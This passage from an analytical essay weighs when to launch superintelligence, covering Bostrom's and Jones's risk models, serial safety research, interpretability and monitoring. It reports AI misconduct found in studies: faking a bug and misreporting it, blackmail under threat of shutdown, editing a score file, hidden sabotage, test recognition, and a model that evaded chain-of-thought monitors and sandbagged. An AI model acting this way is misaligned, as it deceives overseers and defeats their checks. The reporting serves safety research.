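| Discounting, and life after launch ten times as good | none | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and extra years worth less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

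Discounting here means caring less about something only because it is further in the future. It makes people more patient about the launch, because most of what they gain from a successful launch lies centuries ahead, where discounting removes nearly all of its value. A failed launch, however, would take away their near future, which is discounted much less. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest tolerable risk drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore assumes that people care as much about their lives a thousand years from now as about next year.

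A better quality of life after the launch, by contrast, is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should still wait more than three years, because those who die in a failed launch get none of it. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting also switches from favouring a later launch to favouring an earlier one, since impatient people dislike waiting for something so much better than what they have.

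People may also value additional years less as they get more of them. Ten extra years would mean more to someone who expects to live to 30 than to someone who expects to live to 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. He represents this by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so value grows more slowly than length. Estimates of this power in health economics typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85, but there is no direct evidence of how people would value living for centuries. The effect on the launch date is modest except when safety progress is slow.

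A stronger version of the same idea is that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would lengthen the wait significantly, because old people would have little to gain from superintelligence and a failed launch would deprive the young of a normal lifespan. He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the frailty and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that many old people want to keep living even when they are ill, but it doesn't show whether a thousand more years would be worth a large chance of dying now.

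### Why the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier date

Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Someone with ten years left to live loses much more by waiting than someone with sixty. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about four months for the first person and nearly 13 years for the second. Sick people are in the same position as old people. People with hard lives also have reason to prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

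Bostrom adds a moral argument for hurrying based on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and want an earlier launch, their interests should count for more. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, which gives them reason to prefer earlier dates. Their populations are younger, but the gap in life expectancy is larger than the gap in age.

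The argument for the poor depends on them receiving the benefits. Bostrom recognizes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves the question outside the scope of his paper. Suppose a poor person had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the rejuvenation treatments after a successful launch, and otherwise lived the usual 40 years. If the choice were between launching now and never, the highest risk they could tolerate would fall from 97% to 77%. If they expected no treatment and no other improvement, they would have no reason to accept any risk.

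People's preferences about timing may also depend on more than their own interests. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait. Bostrom answers that her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. That is plausible when everyone they care about is already alive.

### An economist's model of the same choice

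The economist Jones (2024) asks in *The AI Dilemma* when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In his basic model, AI makes people richer but carries a constant risk of extinction for as long as they use it, and society chooses how many years to use it. The total risk therefore grows with use, whereas in Bostrom's model it all comes at launch.

In Jones's main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worth having if the extra consumption outweighs the added risk of death, which it does as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Jones starts from a ratio of about six. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the ratio rises as people grow richer, and society should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten.

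How long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years. Survivors would be about 55 times richer, but the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, which many economists consider realistic, society should stop after four and a half years. People would then be only 57% richer, and the total chance of extinction would be about 4%.

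These answers change if AI also lengthens lives. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports Jones's finding that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. A rich person gains little from more consumption, but extra years give them more time to enjoy what they already have. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that longer lives are what make a high risk tolerable. Wealth alone does not justify much risk to a cautious person, so somebody who doubts that superintelligence would extend lives should reject most of the large figures in both models.

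Jones's basic model does not let society pause while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds that option. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code behind his table of the best pauses had made it miss the best overall choice in some cases. The corrected code shows that a pause is worthwhile in some settings where the published table showed none. So waiting can be the better choice when Jones's model includes safety progress.

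### Does the premise settle the answer?

Bostrom's paper drew strong criticism on the online forum LessWrong. One reader complained that its conclusion follows almost entirely from the person-affecting premise. If only existing people count, and only superintelligence can save them from ageing, it is hardly surprising that they should gamble on it. The reader compared this to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing others to avoid it. By the same reasoning, the reader argued, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

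The comparison with a killer is unfair, since a person-affecting view gives full weight to everyone alive and a failed launch would kill them too. The point about earlier generations is stronger. On Bostrom's simplest model, a medieval population with 40 years left should have risked them for any chance better than 1 in 35 of living 1,400 years. If each generation had taken such a gamble, humanity would almost certainly not be here. Most people would call that reckless, partly because we would never have been born.

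Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, or as his own overall view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible and complex view, or one group of members in a "moral parliament", where different moral theories share influence over a decision. If ethics is complicated, he argues, it makes sense to study its parts separately. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it also means that the paper's dates should change once other moral views get some influence.

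People may accept a much later launch if they are willing to give up a tenth of their own expected remaining life to make humanity's future safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Waiting beyond the date that is best for themselves shortens their expected lives only a little at first, while removing a lot of risk. So one can give most of the weight to people now alive and still favour a much later launch than Bostrom's formula gives.

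### What existing people care about

Another objection is that, even if only existing people count, they care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. If such wishes count, extinction harms people now alive in ways that a sum of life years doesn't measure.

Bostrom repeated that concern for parents pushes in the opposite direction from concern for children. On the wish for a comprehensible world, he suggested that AI could help by explaining things better, and that most people already use devices they do not understand. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside.

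That last answer is the least convincing. A living person can want humanity to continue after her death, and an account of what is good for existing people should include that wish. Including it would not commit anyone to the impersonal view or to giving equal weight to trillions of possible descendants. The point about parents and children does not cancel it out either, because people have no similar wish that would make them want a riskier launch.

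People disagree about how strong the wish is. Another reader in the discussion argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence that they give little priority to distant descendants. Bostrom made a similar point about governments, which spend far more on their current citizens than on preventing harm in future centuries. Critics accept that people care less about the future than about the present. But Bostrom's models assume that people are indifferent to extinction apart from the loss of existing lives, and the critics deny this. People can have fewer children, or borrow at the next generation's expense, and still think it would be terrible if there were no next generation.

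In one thought experiment, a procedure kills a random 97% of humanity and gives each survivor 1,400 years of life. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the expected number of life years is the same. Yet most people would find the procedure monstrous. And if humanity's continuation matters even slightly, the launch is worse, because the procedure leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to develop, and that the procedure would produce very unequal outcomes. Both replies rely on something other than expected life years, so they are also reasons not to judge a launch by expected life years alone.

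### Who agrees to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of using the person-affecting restriction as a "deniability clause". If critics attack the case for speed, Bostrom can say he was only exploring a perspective, not recommending anything. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the one about humanity's survival for a future that may never come. He fears that policymakers and company leaders will use Bostrom's paper to justify racing ahead.

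A reader on LessWrong made the same prediction, that people would repeat the surgery comparison and forget the limits of the analysis. Bostrom agreed this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. His own wording makes it more likely. He writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and he condenses his findings into the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pause before deploying it fully. He also states the limits of the analysis and lists many ways a pause could backfire, but people are more likely to repeat the slogan than the assumptions behind it.

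Haggstrom also objects that the paper does not address consent. A heart patient who chooses the operation risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. He suspects that if most people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, might be too much to ask. He proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

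When a LessWrong reader complained that the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that one can analyse a patient's options to help the patient choose. With AI, he said, one can study the consequences of each choice without settling who ought to make it. That is reasonable, but it does not answer Haggstrom's objection, because a higher life expectancy does not give one person the right to gamble with another's life. Bostrom himself expects that the processes that decide the outcome will not be the most legitimate ones. If so, the people who set the date may gain more profit or prestige from an early launch than the others who share the risk.

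## Whether extra time makes the arrival safer

If transition risk stood at 50% and never fell, the basic versions of the launch model and of Bostrom's model would both recommend launching at once. Their reasons for waiting come from the assumption that safety research lowers the risk by a steady fraction each year. Four premises support that assumption:

1. Safety research lowers transition risk.
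2. Safety research needs calendar time, and more researchers cannot fully make up for fewer years.
3. What researchers learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.
4. Advances in capabilities do not raise the need for safety knowledge as fast as research meets it.

The case for delay rests on several assumptions, any of which could fail. If research doesn't lower the risk, more time for research won't help. If money can buy the progress that extra years would have brought, a government could hire more researchers instead of delaying superintelligence. And if lessons from weaker systems don't carry over, or the amount researchers need to know keeps growing, they could work hard for a decade and leave humanity no better prepared.

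### Safer behaviour in today's models

Nobody can measure how much research has reduced the danger from superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists. Researchers can only show that their techniques change how current models behave, and argue from this that the techniques would also make a superintelligence less dangerous.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to make a model more honest without training it on honest behaviour. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, partway through each of ten thousand tasks and asked it a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. To get good answers, they showed it principles from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They then trained it to give the same answers without seeing the principles, but never on how to continue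 the task.

In one test, the model continued 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one by editing the code. The researchers asked for a progress summary and scored it from 0, for openly admitting the fake, to 1, for presenting it as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, it lowered the score on a similar scale from 0.38 to 0.05. The improvement came partly from internal patterns linked to words such as "honestly" and "truth", which the training had strengthened. When the researchers switched those patterns off, the score for the fake bugs rose to 0.22.

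OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports an improvement in a much larger model, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both companies were assessing their own models, and a model may behave well on a test because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and his plan to shut the assistant down. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Researchers found patterns for "fake" and "fictional" inside the model before it had written anything. When they suppressed those patterns and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes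 threatened blackmail.

A superintelligence would presumably recognize tests more easily than Sonnet 4.5 does, so a technique that halves misbehaviour in tests may reduce transition risk by much less than half. But safety research uncovered this problem. Without a way to look inside the model, Anthropic would have seen only a perfect test record. So there is good evidence that safety research improves how models behave and reveals when test results are falsely reassuring, but none that it lowers transition risk by any particular amount a year.

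### Work that more people cannot speed up

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, disagrees with people who say superintelligence is too far off to worry about. Yampolskiy argues that safety mechanisms might take even longer to develop, so we should be glad of the time. How much the extra time helps depends on whether a larger workforce could do the same work sooner.

Nate Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that adding researchers often cannot make up for a lack of time. He distinguishes parallel research, which many people can do at once, from serial research, whose steps must follow one another. Observing how existing models behave is mostly parallel, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds and goals is mostly serial. Soares compares finding those concepts to developing general relativity, which he thinks required years of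 solitary thought. He adds that some fields advance only when a new generation grows up with the old concepts and sees what is wrong with them. A field that needs three such generational changes is unlikely to get through them in five years, however many people join it.

He illustrates this with a simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. The table shows how long the research would take if four people started on the serial pieces immediately and others did the parallel work.

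| Researchers on the parallel work | Years to finish the parallel work | Years to finish everything |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50 | 50 |
| 36 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 25 |
| 180 | 5 | 25 |

In Soares's example, adding researchers brings the finish date forward until there are 36 of them, after which only more time helps. Soares concludes that if AGI were 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal, even if all 900 years of parallel work were completed in exchange.

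Soares was arguing against researchers who defend work that speeds up capabilities by saying it speeds up alignment even more. They can appeal to differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces that term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. But on Soares's model, a project can advance alignment more than capabilities and still do harm, if it uses up years needed for alignment work that must be done in sequence.

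The same model gives little support to short delays. Soares assumed the serial work would take 25 years, a figure he made up for illustration and called optimistic. If AGI were ten years away, a five-year delay would still leave that work unfinished, and the outcome would be no better. But nobody knows how long the work will take, and this uncertainty makes short delays worthwhile. If the necessary time were equally likely to be anything from five to 55 years, each extra year in that range would raise the chance of finishing in time by two percentage points.

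The usual reply is that the field is growing and gets more done each year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* expects a larger field to lower the risk faster, because many people can work on subproblems at once and a larger pool tends to contain better researchers. It also warns that each person may become less productive as numbers grow. Growth greatly shortens parallel work. The 18 researchers who would need 50 years would need only about 13 if their number grew by 20% a year. This is not an argument against delay, because one more year after those 13 would add more work than the first six years combined. Growth helps less with serial work. A larger field can try more lines of thought at once, which makes it more likely that one of them is right, but each still takes as long as before.

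Readers of Soares's note disputed how much alignment work is serial. One pointed out that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows what a solution would involve, even in principle, but that many engineers could help implement one once somebody does. A third doubted that people could reason their way to a solution without feedback from real systems. If so, some of the serial work can't begin until those systems exist.

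Interpretability has involved both kinds of work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recounts how the field developed. Interpretability is a central part of Anthropic's research. When its researchers first looked inside language models, most individual neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons. This blocked progress until researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, could pick out combinations of neurons that stood for a single recognizable concept. After that, much of the work was parallel. Anthropic found over 30 million such combinations in one medium-sized model and used an AI system to describe them. Without the new idea, more people studying neurons one at a time probably would not have found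 these combinations.

Better tools can also turn serial work into parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where engineers must find an improvement, install it and test it, usually over several rounds. Hiring more engineers does not remove the rounds, but an accurate simulator could, because engineers could run many tests at once. The essay argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the tools for dividing it up. In alignment, those tools might include AI systems that do some of the research.

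The same limit applies to the people who build more capable AI. If their work also required a long series of consecutive steps, superintelligence would arrive slowly without anyone delaying it. Soares's worry applies only if alignment needs a longer series of such steps than superintelligence does. One reader guessed that Soares thinks building superintelligence requires little more serial work, but nobody has measured how much either one needs.

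### Looking inside stronger models

Amodei's essay is also a forecast about timing. He wants researchers to be able to examine a model much as a doctor examines a patient with an MRI scanner, finding what is wrong, treating it and scanning again. He argues that observing behaviour isn't enough because a deceptive model would hide its deception, and he compares relying on behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

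In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035). But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

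Amodei suggested that restricting exports of advanced chips to China could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. He thought this might decide whether interpretability is ready in time. On his own dates, though, the lead might not be enough. A two-year delay would move powerful AI from 2027 to 2029, a year before the earliest date he was willing to bet on for interpretability. The lead would be enough if powerful AI came later than his earliest dates, or if interpretability moved faster than he was willing to bet on. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also said that partial progress would help, since each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

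The work by Gurnee and colleagues shows how far one line of this research had come by July 2026. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Changing those numbers slightly changes what the model is likely to write, now or later. The researchers measured this effect and averaged it over a thousand samples of text. For each layer *l*, this gave them a matrix:

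*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list of numbers at layer *l* and position *t* in the text, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying a model's current numbers by this matrix, then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write at some point. The averaging separates a general disposition to mention something from what one particular text calls for. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix.

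The lens often picks out concepts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. For example, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude wrote only "8", but "spider" appeared on the lens's list. To test whether the "spider" pattern affected the answer, they replaced it with the one for "ant", and Claude answered "6". When they removed the strongest patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero.

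The lens has also exposed misbehaviour. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared on the list. Other researchers had trained a model to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where its output looked normal, the list included "secretly" and "fraud".

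Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. This is some evidence that the method carries over to other models. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model, but he expects many false alarms and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He does not expect it to reliably flag everything important, and says basically no existing interpretability technique can. That standard is stricter than Anthropic's goal of detecting most problems, but his assessment suggests the goal was still some way off.

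It is harder to know whether the method would work on a superintelligence. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the patterns change as models get bigger. They found that well-practised skills, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, do not use these patterns, and they warn that misbehaviour might bypass them too if training had reinforced it enough. The lens can also detect only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. It could miss a plan built around any other concept, and a superintelligence might have many such concepts.

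The history of interpretability gives some reason to hope that what researchers learn from today's models will carry over to superintelligence. When they moved from image models to language models, they again found some neurons that stood for recognizable concepts, but they needed a new method to make sense of the rest. If the step to superintelligence is similar, today's research will be useful but incomplete, and researchers will still need time to study systems closer to the final one.

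### When a safety method stops working

A simpler way to monitor many current models is to read their reasoning. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an automatic monitor can search this text for signs of bad intentions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* mentions a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile". Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI has said that the method helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

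The method worked less well on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation and carry out some sabotage tasks without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

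These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The results are therefore weak evidence that Astra has bad intentions, though they are good evidence that reading its reasoning would be a less reliable way to detect them.

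Astra's design may be part of the reason. It is a looped transformer, which runs information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning before writing anything. Forkast links this design to less readable reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

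If the design caused the loss, an engineering decision made a safety method less useful, and developers could avoid such losses by agreeing to keep reasoning readable. Without an agreement, extra years also give them time to find other designs that are efficient but hard to inspect. Researchers would then spend part of the delay replacing methods they already had. They may even have to adapt the Jacobian lens, because Gurnee and colleagues developed it for models in which information passes through each layer only once. OpenAI itself concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment other than reading the chain of thought.

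### A gap with two moving sides

Safety readiness depends on both what researchers know and what the arriving system requires. Suppose that aligning the system requires solving 100 problems, and researchers have solved 40. Over the next year they solve six more, but developers also adopt a design that makes two of the old solutions useless and adds four new problems. Researchers have now solved 44 of 104 problems, so 60 remain unsolved, the same number as a year earlier. If developers had kept the old design, 54 would remain.

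The number of unsolved problems did not change that year, but the share of problems solved rose from 40% to 42%, so whether the year brought any progress depends on which measure we use. Real problems also differ in difficulty and importance, so we could learn little about the risk from either number.

Today's models need more safeguards each year because they can do more. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people whenever it arrived, so many of the safeguards it needs may stay the same. Researchers could therefore fall behind the newest models while still getting closer to being ready for superintelligence. A superintelligence would need more safeguards if people changed what they planned to build, for example by choosing a design that is harder to inspect or by giving the system more power with less supervision.

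But growing capabilities make the years before superintelligence more dangerous. OpenAI classes Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber abilities. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies and monitoring everything it does internally. Astra may misbehave half as often as Sol, but if each incident could do twice as much damage, the expected harm would be no lower.

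Greater capability can also improve safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that better models may understand instructions better and become more robust. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly harder than Sol to trick into breaking its rules and better at resisting hidden instructions in the material it reads. Such improvements should prevent much misuse and many accidents, but they would help much less against a system that understood exactly what its developers wanted and pursued something else.

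So premise four is plausible for superintelligence if developers stick with designs that researchers can inspect. If they keep switching to designs that are harder to inspect, a delay might not improve readiness.

### No common unit for safety and capabilities

Measures of capability are imperfect, but they allow comparisons over time. METR's time horizons, for example, put models released years apart on the same scale. Safety has no equivalent measure. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards without reducing them to a common scale. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades for their safety practices. A company might improve its grade by publishing a safety plan or protecting whistleblowers. Those steps may be good, but nobody knows how much they lower transition risk, and a letter grade cannot be compared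 with a time horizon in hours.

The rates of safety progress in the timing models rest on guesses and forecasters' judgments. An exercise that Amodei describes could provide a better measure. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. Researchers could repeat this with every new generation of models, using the same number of people and hours each time. If the share of flaws they found stayed constant, safety methods would be just keeping up with capabilities, and if it rose, they would be gaining. The results would probably be too optimistic, since planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but the trend would still be informative.

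The comparison between Astra and Sol is a small step in this direction, although it covers only two models and OpenAI ran it on its own products. Its main results were that flags for serious misbehaviour fell by about half, but the model became better at evading the monitors. If monitoring continues to weaken, improvements in measured behaviour will become harder to trust, because fewer flags could mean that models behave better or that they conceal more.

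## Whether a delay is worth more now or close to the end

The basic timing formulas assume that each year of research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. But safety researchers in 2010 had no capable language models to study, while researchers with a finished AGI could test their ideas on the system they were worried about. So a government that can obtain only one year of delay must decide when to use it.

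Some people who work on AI safety think a year of delay is worth far more late than early, because society invests more in safety and the research becomes more useful as danger approaches. By one estimate, most of the field's work so far has been worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe would be.

If that is right, it can make sense to give up time now to gain time later. Suppose faster AI progress today brings superintelligence a year closer but uses up the easy improvements, so that later progress slows and adds back half a year near the end. If late years are worth twice as much as early ones, the loss and gain cancel out. If they are worth ten times as much, the net gain is equivalent to four early years. By the same reasoning, the world might be safer if OpenAI had been able to build GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in 2010. Developers would have run out of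 easy improvements sooner, and everyone else would have had longer to respond. However, the exchange is risky because the year is certain to be lost, while the half-year comes back only if later progress slows.

### Bostrom's two phases

In a longer version of his model, Bostrom distinguishes early years from late ones. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and wide deployment. In Phase 1, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can probe the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

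The table shows one of his eight scenarios, in which AGI is ten years away. The last column follows from his rates.

| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 10 years | 5% | 30% |
| First burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 21% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 16% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 12% |
| Long tail | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

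The first 1.3 years of the pause reduce risk by 48%, more than the 40% reduction over the ten years before the pause. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate his reasoning and did not measure them.

Bostrom then works out how long people now alive should want the pause to last, assuming they discount later years at 3%, expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, and value each extra year less than the one before. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is between 3.6 months and 1.3 years in seven of the eight scenarios, and 4.1 years in the other. Many of his answers are less precise than they look, because they fall exactly at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where he assumes progress suddenly slows.

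The pauses are short because people die while they wait. If the aim is humanity's survival instead, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the launch model gives a pause of about 53 years for the scenario in the table. Researchers would make most of their progress in the first two years, but even a 2% yearly fall in the risk from superintelligence would be worth waiting for until that risk was below 5%. Bostrom's model therefore supports a late pause under either aim, but the pause is short only under his.

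The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. If AGI already exists and the risk starts at 80%, Bostrom's best pause is 6.3 years. The best pause would shrink to 2.6 years if weaker AI systems doubled the death rate, and grow to 18 years if medicine cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

### When it pays to hurry towards AGI

Bostrom also considers the case where people can shorten Phase 1, even to nothing. In that case, at 5% progress a year, someone who starts from a 50% risk should want AGI immediately, followed by a 1.3-year pause, whether AGI would otherwise have taken five, ten or twenty years. This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor". At a starting risk of 80%, they should launch about seven years from now, and at 95%, about ten years from now.

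These results depend on the pause taking place. The next table gives the risk at launch in the ten-year scenario, again starting from 50%.

| | No pause | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives now | 50% | 26% |
| AGI arrives in ten years | 30% | 16% |

Arriving quickly and then pausing is slightly safer than arriving slowly and launching at once. But if developers hurry and then don't pause, the risk is 50%, the highest in the table. Anyone who wants to speed up AGI for the sake of the late burst needs good reason to expect the pause, and competition may prevent it.

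The safest combination is to arrive slowly and pause. At a starting risk of 50%, it is not the best option in Bostrom's model, but only because many people now alive would die during the ten years. Over that decade, a background risk to humanity's survival of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1%, while the chance of a successful launch rises from 74% to 84%. So the late burst is a reason to save some delay for the end, but if the goal is humanity's survival, it is not a reason to hurry beforehand.

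Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 very much, since it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He thinks company leaders or policymakers may have more control over the pause, and that a small change to it probably matters more than an equally small change to Phase 1. He adds that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to accept another when it would be useful.

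### Letting test results decide

In a further model, Bostrom drops the assumption that the person choosing the pause knows how dangerous the system is. When AGI first exists, its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety research then reduces the true risk on the same schedule as before. Researchers run a new test each time the risk has fallen by 20% of its level at the last one. A system with a risk of *r* fails a test with probability *r* and otherwise passes.

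The seven starting risks average 50%, so by the first test the average has fallen to 40%. A safer system is more likely to pass, so Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, lowers the estimate to about 24% after a pass and raises it to about 64% after a failure. At the speed of the first burst, the first test would come after roughly two months. When progress slows to 5% a year, more than four years pass between tests, so most of the useful evidence also comes early in the pause.

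Fixing the launch date in advance would mean ignoring these results. The best plan is therefore to follow a rule based on the record so far, launching if the estimated risk is low enough and otherwise continuing to work. If AGI exists now and later progress is 5% a year, the average wait under this rule is 1.4 years when the system's true starting risk is 1%, and 8.9 years when it is 99%. Nobody in the model ever learns the true risk, but the waits differ because dangerous systems fail more often.

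Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In this scenario, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where progress continues at 10% a year after the burst, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers can launch systems that pass without waiting for the rest. In both scenarios, testing leaves people now alive better off on average.

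Bostrom's tests cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, and he assumes that systems do not game them. A dangerous system that recognized the tests and behaved well during them would pass more often than the rule assumes, and each pass would bring its launch closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" show why this is a serious concern. Bostrom also warns that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

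### The case for learning first

Bostrom's models assume that AI can kill everyone only at launch. A lab can keep a finished AGI for years while researchers study it, and the system never escapes, although he does consider a general rise in the death rate. Gan drops this assumption and applies the distinction between state risk and transition risk to takeoff itself. Running the current AI system adds danger every month (state risk), and each advance to a stronger system adds more, depending on the size of the advance (transition risk). Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion, and in Gan's basic version, knowledge from weak systems protects equally well against strong ones.

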